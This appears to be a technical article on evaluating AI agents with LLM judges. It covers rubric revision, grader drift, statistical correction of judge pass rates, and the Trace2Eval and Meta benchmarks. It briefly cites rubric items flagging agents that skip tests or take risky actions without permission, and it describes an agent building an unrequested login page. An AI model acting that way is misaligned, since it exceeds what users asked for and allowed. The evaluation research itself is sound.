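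When a reply must meet every rule, adding a rule can only turn passes into failures, so she needs to reread only the six good replies. Relaxing a rule has the opposite effect, so she would need to reread only the replies that failed because of it. If she changes what a rule means, as the participants did with hashtags, there may be wrong grades among both the good and the bad replies.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) recommends using code to relabel examples wherever it can apply the new definition, and sending people only the ambiguous cases that the change affects. The shop could search for replies that mention a delivery time, then ask the reviewer whether "usually within five days" counts as a promise.

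More detailed labels also help. *Machine Teaching* (2017) describes an earlier version of the problem, called concept evolution, in which someone labels web pages about gardening and later decides that botanical gardens don't belong. If they had labelled botanical gardens separately from the start, they could easily move the whole group. The shop could likewise store separate answers about the amount, the destination and any promised date, and calculate the verdict from them. It could then change which answers count without rereading the replies, but it would still have to reread them to answer a question it hadn't thought of before.

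A dataset should record the rubric version, grader and date for each grade. The dataset's own version number may not identify the rubric used, since a team can edit a rubric without editing any row. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool for developing judge criteria, which similarly saves the definition of the criteria with the data under evaluation. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for LLM judges, covers whether a team changed its criteria after tuning the judge and how it decided to stop.

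Changing one clause in a definition can reverse a label. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three models labelled a report of about a dozen people protesting outside a school. All three included it under a definition that required three participants and excluded it under one that required 50.

A change of rubric, like a change of dataset version, means the team has to regrade the old agent's stored replies before comparing that agent with a new one.

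### Whether revised criteria excuse the agent

Reviewers who read outputs before settling the criteria risk coming to accept whatever the agent usually does. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have done this, since they were responding to the model's behaviour and the task had not changed.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found evidence both for this worry and for the value of reading outputs. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition or mathematics teaching. All of them first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised or added to those criteria after reading three outputs.

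The outputs revealed failures that people had missed. One output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, and a dietitian responded with a rule excluding both. But all three groups also wrote criteria that described features already present in the outputs, such as bullet points or an encouraging tone. Before reading the outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions and none about whether the answer was understandable. Afterwards, the averages were 0.6 and 4.2, respectively. These figures count what people wrote or revised at each stage, so they don't show that the dietitians abandoned the earlier criteria. The study also had no group that revised its criteria without seeing outputs, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the criteria a second time.

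Fixing the criteria in advance is also risky, because they may omit important failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an early list of failure types left out the ones that turned out to dominate the project's own traces. A team using only that list would have missed those failures, however consistently it graded.

A sensible compromise is to let the team add a stricter rule, such as one against promising dates, after seeing a bad reply. The team should relax a rule only for a reason that would hold for any agent, such as a change in the shop's policy or evidence of what customers need. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write detailed criteria before seeing outputs and review outputs later if time allows. The team can then compare any relaxed rules with those original criteria.

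### Writing a rubric from traces

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reading each trace from the request to the final state, noting the first error that caused later ones, and then grouping the notes into roughly five to ten themes. It repeats the common advice to start with at least 100 traces, but says nobody has measured whether this is the right number. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents doing research tasks, experts kept reading traces until they found no new kinds of failure. That is a reason to stop, but only for the agents in the sample.

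Models can speed up the work. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), models read real conversations and agent traces and proposed behaviours that separated successes from failures. Experts merged, split and clarified the proposals, and the final rubric included 13 yes-or-no signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. Rubrics can also be learned from experts' written comments. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), such rubrics came to cover more of the important reference criteria in five of six fields, but on average they also included slightly more criteria that were inappropriate. An LLM judge compared the rubrics with the reference criteria, so these results also depend on the judge being right.

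Models do much worse when they revise rubrics without human labels. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), one model deleted an open-ended check for completeness from nearly every rubric as vague, and the share of unplanned faults that the rubrics caught fell from 100% to 25% or less. In another test, rubrics passed just 5.6% of correct reports after three rounds of self-review. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised this to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the rubrics still caught every fault they had caught before. When the models resumed self-review, they removed the changes based on the labels.

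### When the rubric stays the same but the graders change

Freezing a rubric doesn't stop graders' standards from changing. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They selected votes on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address.

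In 2024, however, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start. Choosing between two answers seems to be more stable over time than deciding whether an answer is good enough. The records didn't include the text of the questions or answers, so harder questions could explain part of the rise. But the rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, topic and difficulty. Arena voters also had no written rubric, which might have slowed the change.

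A team can check its reviewers' consistency by secretly putting some old outputs back in the annotation queue. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, did this with 80 items. One annotator repeated their original label on 61 items and the second on 67. The second annotator also labelled more items "annoying" in a batch done on a later day, with the rate for one group of papers rising from 5.6% to 10.0%.

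Old labelled outputs can also reveal that a judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Since neither the outputs nor the labels change, any shift in the gap between judge and labels must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch to a different judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

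People labeled these fixed outputs using the rubric they had at the time. If the shop adds its rule about dates to the judge's prompt, the judge's grades will start to differ from the old labels, and Li's method will correctly detect that the judge has changed. The shop then has to regrade the fixed outputs under the new rule before it can use them to estimate the judge's errors or statistically correct the judge's scores.

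## Correcting an automated judge with human labels

Suppose the shop's LLM judge grades 2,000 refund replies and passes 80% of them. The judge wrongly passes some replies and wrongly fails others. These errors rarely cancel out, so a human reviewer would probably pass a different share. To estimate that share, the shop can have people label a sample under the current rubric and measure how often the judge is wrong.

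### The correction formula

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, where human labels determine which outputs are good or bad. EvalGen's coverage is the same as specificity, and its false failure rate is one minus sensitivity.

The judge's passes come partly from good outputs and partly from bad ones:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

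Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected rate is

(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 76.9%

As a check, if 769 of 1,000 replies are good and 231 are bad, the judge passes about 731 of the good ones and 69 of the bad ones, for a total of 800.

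Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on how good the agent is. A weak agent produces many bad outputs that the judge can pass by mistake, so its score is too high. A strong agent's outputs are mostly good, so the judge wrongly fails more of them than it wrongly passes, and the score is too low. For the shop's judge, the bias changes direction at a true rate of 85.7%. An agent with a true rate of 50% would score 62.5%, and one at 95% would score about 91.8%.

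The judge also makes improvements look smaller than they are. Each percentage point of real improvement adds only 0.65 points to the reported rate. This factor of 0.65 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes bad outputs as often as good ones. The formula divides by J, so it can't be used when J is 0 and the judge's verdicts contain no information about quality.

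### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The shop knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of labels. A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in those two figures as well as in the reported rate. Lee and colleagues start from this approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here p is the reported rate, θ the corrected rate, se the sensitivity and sp the specificity. The judge has graded n outputs, and people have labelled m₀ outputs as bad and m₁ as good. With 2,000 judged replies and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is 76.9% ± 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, mainly by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels. With that adjustment, the interval runs from about 71% to 85%.

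If the shop treated the judge's verdicts as correct, it would report 80% ± 1.8 points, a much narrower interval that excludes the corrected rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

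Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of replies, the shop's margin of error would shrink only from 6.6 to 6.0 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

The team can get slightly more out of those labels by choosing how many go to each kind of output. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio is approximately

bad labels / good labels = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − sp)/(1 − se)]

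For the shop, the ratio of bad to good replies to label is 0.25 × √6, or about 0.61, so 200 labels should cover about 76 bad replies and 124 good ones. Most replies are good, so an error in the estimated sensitivity affects more of the total. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the formula to divide the remaining labels.

The recommended split helps only slightly here, giving a margin of 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 for an even split and about 6.8 for a random sample. This split is also hard to arrange, since nobody knows whether a reply is good until someone has labelled it. The team shouldn't look for bad replies only among those the judge failed, because that would leave out the bad replies the judge passed and make its specificity look better than it is.

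### When labels alone work better

A team that has paid for 200 labels could skip the judge and report the share of good outputs among them. If the correction formula were the only alternative, this would be the better choice for the shop, because a random sample of 200 gives a margin of 5.8 points without the judge and 6.8 with it.

Lee and colleagues work out when the formula does better, assuming that judging is free and unlimited. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the true pass rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With sensitivity and specificity at 90%, the pass rate must be between about 17% and 83%. Many agents in production should pass more often than that, so the formula would need an even more accurate judge to do better for them.

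Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the formula to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models' answers. Arena voters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them.

Other ways of combining the judge with the labels can do better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the formula with prediction-powered inference (PPI), which measures how far the judge overstates the pass rate on the labelled sample and subtracts that amount from its rate on the other outputs. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

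estimate = human pass rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose reviewers pass 75% of the 200 labelled replies, while the judge passes 78% of those and 80% of the rest. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more than its share of bad replies, so the estimate should be higher than 75%. The multiplier λ sets the size of the correction and depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For the shop's judge, the best value is about 0.66, which gives 75 + 0.66 × (80 − 78), or 76.3%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to 0, and the estimate would be based on the human labels alone.

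The published variance formulas give these margins for the shop, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 2,000 other replies that only the judge has graded:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | ±1.8, around a biased figure |
| Correction formula | ±6.8 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 |
| PPI | ±4.9 |
| PPI++ | ±4.4 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large random samples, PPI is always more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail labels, three methods reach the best possible precision: PPI++, maximum likelihood (which fits the pass rate and both error rates together), and an estimator that Chen and colleagues derive from efficiency theory.

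They also tried the methods on 414 to 494 Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, treating a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The formula's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. PPI++ and the two equally precise methods gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, but the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points. With judges this weak and so few labels, even the best methods seem to have gained nothing over counting the labelled votes.

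The ranking of the methods changes when the labelled sample isn't random. The shop's annotation queue has a far higher share of failures than ordinary traffic. If 100 of 200 queued replies are good, the judge passes 95 of them and 30 of the bad ones, a pass rate of 62.5% when the true rate is 50%. PPI would subtract this 12.5-point overstatement from the judge's 80% pass rate on ordinary traffic and give 67.5%, well below the true rate for that traffic. The correction formula still gives 76.9%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of good and bad replies. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for the formula, while Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to later work.

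The formula's advantage depends on the judge making the same mistakes on queued replies as on ordinary ones. Customers may have flagged the bad replies with the most obvious faults, which the judge may also detect more easily. If the judge's specificity in the queue were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the shop would get a corrected rate of 80% and conclude that the judge's uncorrected rate was accurate. Shops can avoid this problem by labeling a random sample or by weighting each label using its recorded sampling rate.

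### Comparing two versions of an agent

A judge can make different mistakes on different agents, so the sensitivity and specificity measured on agent A's replies may not apply to agent B's. Reusing them would halve the labelling, but could mean correcting agent B's results with the wrong error rates.

If agent B writes shorter replies, the shop's judge, which favours long ones, might pass 87% of agent B's good replies instead of 95%, with its specificity still at 0.70. With a true pass rate of 80%, agent B would then get a reported rate of 75.6%, which agent A's correction would turn into 70.2%. This would make agent B look about ten points worse than agent A if A's true rate were also 80%, and about equal to A if A's true rate were 70%.

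Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for the error in agent B's corrected rate:

error = [θ_B × (se_B − se_A) − (1 − θ_B) × (sp_B − sp_A)] / J_A

In the example this is 0.80 × (−0.08) / 0.65, or −9.8 points. A low J makes the error larger.

Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the correct answers are known. The judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, and the shared correction used labels from Qwen's answers only. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

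| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate corrections | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In mathematics, the shared correction turned a near-tie into a clear loss for Gemma, and in biology it reversed the result. When both models share a correction, the formula divides the raw difference by J, so it can magnify a difference that has the wrong sign but can never correct the sign.

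The biology judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since a model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning. Even so, anyone using the judge to estimate accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, as it did in biology, the models shouldn't share a correction. Sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. It did in mathematics, and the shared formula still did worse there than PPI++ with separate corrections. PPI++ also did better in biology, though it overstated Gemma's lead threefold, and it used no more labels in total than the shared formula. For close comparisons, the shop should label replies from both agents and treat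 a small difference as unresolved.

### Answers repaired after a user's complaint

A judge may also make different mistakes on two versions because it misses corrections in one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that this happens with answers corrected in response to user feedback.

For a controlled test, the researchers took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash made 2,000 faulty answers by planting one of four kinds of fault in separate copies of each: it reversed cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted the logic. It also wrote short complaints in the style of a user, saying how to fix each fault. For a second test, the researchers found 1,000 real complaints in public chat logs. They used a model to remove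 complaints that reflected only one user's taste, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe, and it removed about half.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro first checked each revision against the complaint to see whether the fault was gone. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without the complaint and picked the better one.

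| Faults and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 pairs |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 pairs |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 pairs |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 pairs |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B's planted faults.)

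The last column covers only pairs in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other didn't. On Gemini's revisions of real answers, the judge chose the unfixed revision in 62.8% of these pairs. A model also judged less accurately on faults that it couldn't repair without the complaint. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of answers with planted faults, it chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the fault without the complaint, and in 72.2% of cases where it needed the complaint.

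The title's claim that models cannot detect this signal is too strong. When the judge compared an original answer with its faulty copy, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time, so it could usually detect the fault when little else differed. Revisions made without a complaint contained more style changes, which probably made the fault harder for the judge to detect.

The results on real chats are also less certain than those on planted faults. When people checked whether revisions had fixed the fault, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real ones. Some of the 215 pairs may therefore not contain one fixed and one unfixed answer. Nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand, because people found the long answers too hard to compare.

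*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes feedback in conversations as noisy for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who dispute this conclusion, report that Liu and colleagues also compared answers regenerated with and without feedback, and that a reward model gave higher scores to those regenerated without it. That result supports the claim that using feedback may not raise an automatic score. It doesn't establish that the feedback failed to fix the users' problems, because the reward model may have missed the repairs.

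Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. This is partly unsurprising because the complaints about planted faults contained the solution, but vaguer complaints also helped. Naming the problem without the solution raised the share of faults fixed by about 6 points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10. The researchers expect complaints to help in training too but did not test this. Their filter rejected about half of the real complaints, so feedback can be noisy overall and still contain useful corrections.

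The shop's simplest remedy is to give the judge the customer's complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with people about planted faults when it was told what to look for. If a customer writes that the refund never reached her card, the judge should check where the money went instead of picking the better-sounding reply.

### Whether a judge's criticism is right

Judges often explain their verdicts, and engineers may use the explanations to decide what to fix. But a judge can be right that a step is wrong and mistaken about why. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had people grade such explanations for agents doing simulated retail customer service and data-analysis tasks.

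Three judge configurations examined every step an agent took. One used Qwen3-235B, and the other two used GPT-OSS-120B with low and high reasoning. Each judge saw only what the agent had seen up to that step. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then read the whole trace and graded every criticism the judges had made. On the 15 traces that all three graded, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

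The dataset contains 1,131 criticisms from 225 traces:

| Judge | Criticisms | Right step | Right step and correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| All | 1,131 | 75% | 49% |

These percentages come from adding up the published counts. Pisupati and colleagues report about 88% and 65% for their strongest judge, figures that don't match the totals for any of the three judges.

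About half of all criticisms were therefore fully correct, and another quarter identified a real error but explained it badly. In the grinder session, a criticism of the second kind might flag the policy search but give the missing request for a photograph as the reason. An engineer who followed it would add a needless question and leave the wrong policy in place.

Some of the mistaken flags may be due to the judges' instructions, which were to report any inefficient or unnecessary step. A step that looks unnecessary at the time may turn out to be useful, and only the human graders could see what happened next.

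Counsel measures precision, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong. The correction formula needs specificity, the share of wrong steps that the judge flags. Counsel can't be used to estimate this because people reviewed only flagged steps and didn't look for errors the judges had missed. The two measures can differ considerably. Among 1,000 refund replies, the shop's judge fails about 162 bad ones and 38 good ones, so its precision is 81%. But it fails only 162 of the 231 bad replies, so its specificity is about 70%. Reviewers who read only the failures would never see the 69 bad replies it passed.

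## Two test sets for agents in use: Trace2Eval and Meta's analytics benchmark

Even with a perfect judge, a pass rate describes only the tasks in the test set, which may differ from what users ask for. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, addressed this by rebuilding users' coding sessions as tests. Meta's analysts instead wrote 519 test questions for an agent that answers questions about data. Developers ran these so often that She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied how many could be skipped.

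### Choosing 129 tasks from 20,000 sessions

Shi and colleagues started with about 20,000 sessions from a coding-agent service in June and July 2026, randomly sampling roughly the same number each day. A model identified 14,603 of them as about code. It also gave each session six labels: a broad and a detailed label for the kind of task, a broad and a detailed label for the technical field, one for the setting where the result would be used, and one for the user's job.

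An algorithm then picked 300 candidates with the same mix of labels as the 14,603. For example, 68% of the coding sessions came from software developers, so the target was 204 of the 300. The algorithm added sessions one at a time, choosing whichever did most to fill the remaining gaps across all six labels.

The researchers checked the match using total variation, the share of one set that would have to change category to match the other. Across the six labels, it ranged from 0.6% to 2.3% for the 300 candidates and from 23% to 79% for 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench. Bug fixing accounts for 67% of those SWE-bench tasks but only 14% of the coding sessions that had a task label.

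The match is close partly because the algorithm was optimising for these same labels. About half the coding sessions had no task label, so the comparison of task types leaves them out.

A model then voted five times on whether to keep each of the 300 candidates, and people settled the close votes. The rules excluded trivial edits, simple lookups, requests that couldn't be understood because context was missing, near-duplicates, and tasks that depended on private files or on systems that required a login. This left 129 tasks. The algorithm ran again at this stage to preserve the mix of labels, but the published distances are for the 300 candidates, so they don't show how well the final 129 match.

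Leaving out the trivial edits probably makes agents score lower than they would on real users' requests, while leaving out the tasks that depend on private systems may make them score higher. If the online shop built its test set this way, it would drop both "Where is my parcel?" and any refund that needs the live payment system. Trace2Eval is therefore better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how often users get what they want.

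### Rebuilding the user's files and software

A trace contains what the agent read and did, but not a copy of the user's computer. To run another agent on the same request, Shi and colleagues had to reconstruct the files and software that were on the computer before the session began.

They used a set of agents for this. The first collects every file the trace shows, undoes the changes made during the session, and leaves out files the original agent created. If only part of a file appears in the trace, a second agent keeps that part and writes the rest to fit. It can also write a whole missing file from clues such as the names other files use to refer to it. A third agent downloads public datasets and similar material.

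The software present at the start of the test is reconstructed from the order of events. If the original agent used a package without installing it, the package must already have been there. If the agent installed it at step 12, the test should start without the package.

The researchers then replay the session, running the original tool calls in order in the rebuilt environment. A model compares each result with the recorded one and scores it from 0 to 1. The average is the replay score. Low-scoring calls show what needs repair, and the cycle repeats, usually up to three times, before a person checks the result.

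In a trial on 143 coding sessions, 132 could be rebuilt and scored. Repairs guided by replay raised their mean replay score from 0.8192 to 0.9175. Ten of the other sessions needed unsupported hardware or platforms, and one had an incomplete assessment. Counting all eleven as zero would lower the final mean to about 0.85.

A separate trial tested only the reconstructed files. Of 100 sessions, 57 needed files from the user's computer. People could assess 46 of the reconstructions and accepted 38 of those, or 82.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 69% to 91%. Both trials used calibration samples, so neither figure is a success rate for the 129 tasks, which were chosen partly because they looked recoverable.

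A reconstructed task can also get a high replay score while lacking something essential. If 49 of 50 calls match perfectly and the last fails because a database is missing, the score is 0.98, but the task may be impossible. Replay also checks only the route that the original agent took. A different agent might open a file that the first one never touched, and that file may be missing or have contents that a model made up. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some finished tasks lack essential files even after human checks, so an agent may fail one of these tasks because the reconstruction is bad.

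### How well the judge agrees with people

Most of these requests have many acceptable solutions, so Trace2Eval grades the finished work against a rubric with eleven dimensions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The dimensions came from people's written explanations of why they preferred one piece of coding work over another. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned whether the requested functions were there, and 33.8% mentioned whether the code ran. Experts then set the weight of each dimension. The requests come from real use, but the scoring doesn't include the original users' reactions, so reviewers set the standard of quality.

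For each piece of work, other agents inspect the code and try running it, and a judge model grades the evidence. The score is the average of three such rounds. To test the judge, two people independently graded 56 pieces of work. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. The last column averages the judge's agreement with each person.

| Dimension | Weight | Between the two people | Between judge and people |
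|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements implemented | 22.5% | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Code runs | 20% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Data is genuine | 7.5% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Readability | 7.5% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Robustness | 10% | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Time and memory use | 5% | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Cost of repair | 5% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Architecture | 7.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Interface and interaction | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Presentation of information | 5% | 0.37 | 0.29 |
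| Extra features | 2.5% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The judge did about as well as a second person on architecture, but much worse on whether the work met the requirements, the criterion with the largest weight. On readability, even the two people agreed no more than chance would predict, so there was little human agreement for the judge to match.

Shi and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result. A third person reviewed the first two people's grades and set a final grade. The judge agreed with the final grade on whether the work deserved more than a 0 in 93.0% of cases, compared with an average of 92.9% for the first two people. But these figures combine grades of 1 and 2 and aren't corrected for chance agreement. On the full three-point scale, the judge's weighted kappa with the final grades was only 0.17. Shi and colleagues describe no held-out set for this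 test, so agreement on new work could be even lower.

The judge may therefore be good enough to identify unusable work, but it is much less reliable on the finer grades, which are needed to measure small differences between agents.

Some of the published scores for individual dimensions also differ by fixed amounts. The scores cover 19 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, each scored before and after revision. In all 38 rows, the score for implementing requirements is exactly 2.0 points higher than the score for running code, and the score for presentation is exactly 1.6 points higher than the score for interaction. If the dimensions had been measured separately, these gaps would almost certainly vary. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, so its scores for individual dimensions aren't reliable evidence of an agent's strengths.

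### Whether feedback from the rubric supports the rubric

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the rubric could help agents improve their work. They turned each low grade into instructions, had the same agent revise its work, and graded the revision. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points out of 100. The researchers present this as evidence that the rubric captures what users care about.

Some of this gain came from having a second try. In a control condition, the agent received its first version and the original request again, without feedback, and scores rose by about 4.3 points on average across the published results. The feedback therefore added about 5.8 points. In the 18 combinations with task-by-task results, about one in five revisions made with feedback scored lower than the original.

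The remaining 5.8 points don't show that the rubric is right, because the same rubric was used to write the instructions and grade the revisions. If the shop's rubric gave points for apologising three times, telling the agent to add apologies would raise its score, but customers might find the replies worse. Such a gain shows that the agent can follow the feedback and that the judge's scores respond to the changes.

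One of the paper's examples shows both real improvement and this problem. A user asked the agent to add a login endpoint (an address where other programs can send login details) to an existing application. The first version didn't compile. After feedback, the agent fixed it, and the endpoint returned the right response when tested, which is good evidence of improvement regardless of the rubric score.

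But the agent also built a login page, though the paper describes the task only as adding the endpoint. The work's score rose from 47 to 98.5, and nearly half of the gain came from interface, presentation and extra features. This example weights all eleven dimensions equally, while the benchmark gives these three a combined weight of 15%. The user may have liked the page or had to delete it.

A stronger evaluation would have people compare revisions made with and without feedback and choose which they would rather receive, without seeing the rubric or knowing which revisions used feedback. Writing tests of the requested behaviour before the revisions are made would also help.

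### Running fewer of Meta's 519 questions

Meta's analytics agent has tens of thousands of users a month. Its benchmark contains no user data, and an automatic grader marks each answer pass or fail. A full run takes about three hours, so testing every change to a prompt or tool is slow.

She and Lin collected 574 past runs over 52 days. They used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to design ways of running fewer questions, then tested these on the 287 runs from the remaining days. Splitting by time matters because a team can only use past results to choose what to run next. A random split would have based the methods partly on results from later versions of the agent.

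They compared four approaches:

- A random sample runs some of the questions and reports their pass rate.
- Caching reuses old verdicts for questions whose results have been stable over the past week, and runs the rest.
- A fixed subset is chosen once to represent the whole benchmark. The best method sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal groups and took the middle question from each.
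- Adaptive testing chooses each question based on how the agent did on the previous ones.

The table shows each estimate's average distance from the full pass rate, in percentage points. Caching can't be set to run an exact number of questions, so its figures are for the closest available settings, which ran about 105, 201 and 299 questions.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
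|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Cached verdicts | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

Random sampling does fairly well because 200 questions is 39% of the benchmark. A random sample would need about 260 questions to match a carefully chosen fixed subset of 200, so the fixed subset uses about 60 fewer questions per run.

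Developers also use these scores to rank versions of the agent. With 200 questions, the fixed subset's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.859 with the full benchmark's. If no runs are tied, the two rankings agree on the order of about 93% of pairs. The other 7% are probably mostly pairs of runs with similar scores, which are often the ones a developer is trying to choose between.

### How adaptive testing chooses a question

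Adaptive testing comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Fisher information measures how much a result helps to estimate the agent's ability. In the Rasch model it is

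information = p × (1 − p)

For an agent with an ability of 0, three questions would give:

| Difficulty | Chance of a pass | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 |

The middle question gives about 2.4 times as much information as either of the others. An agent of this ability will probably pass the easy question and fail the hard one, so those results usually add little. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that information is highest when a pass and a fail are equally likely and approaches zero as the result becomes certain.

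The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It would be 1/√25, or 0.20, with one hundred questions like the middle one, and 1/√10.5, or 0.31, with one hundred like the hard one.

Adaptive testing therefore starts with a question of middling difficulty. If the agent passes, its estimated ability rises and the next question is harder. If it fails, the next one is easier. As long as the benchmark has enough questions near the agent's level, the agent will pass about half the questions it gets, however good it is, so its raw pass rate is useless as a score. She and Lin instead use the estimated ability to predict the results of the questions that weren't run, and combine these predictions with the actual results.

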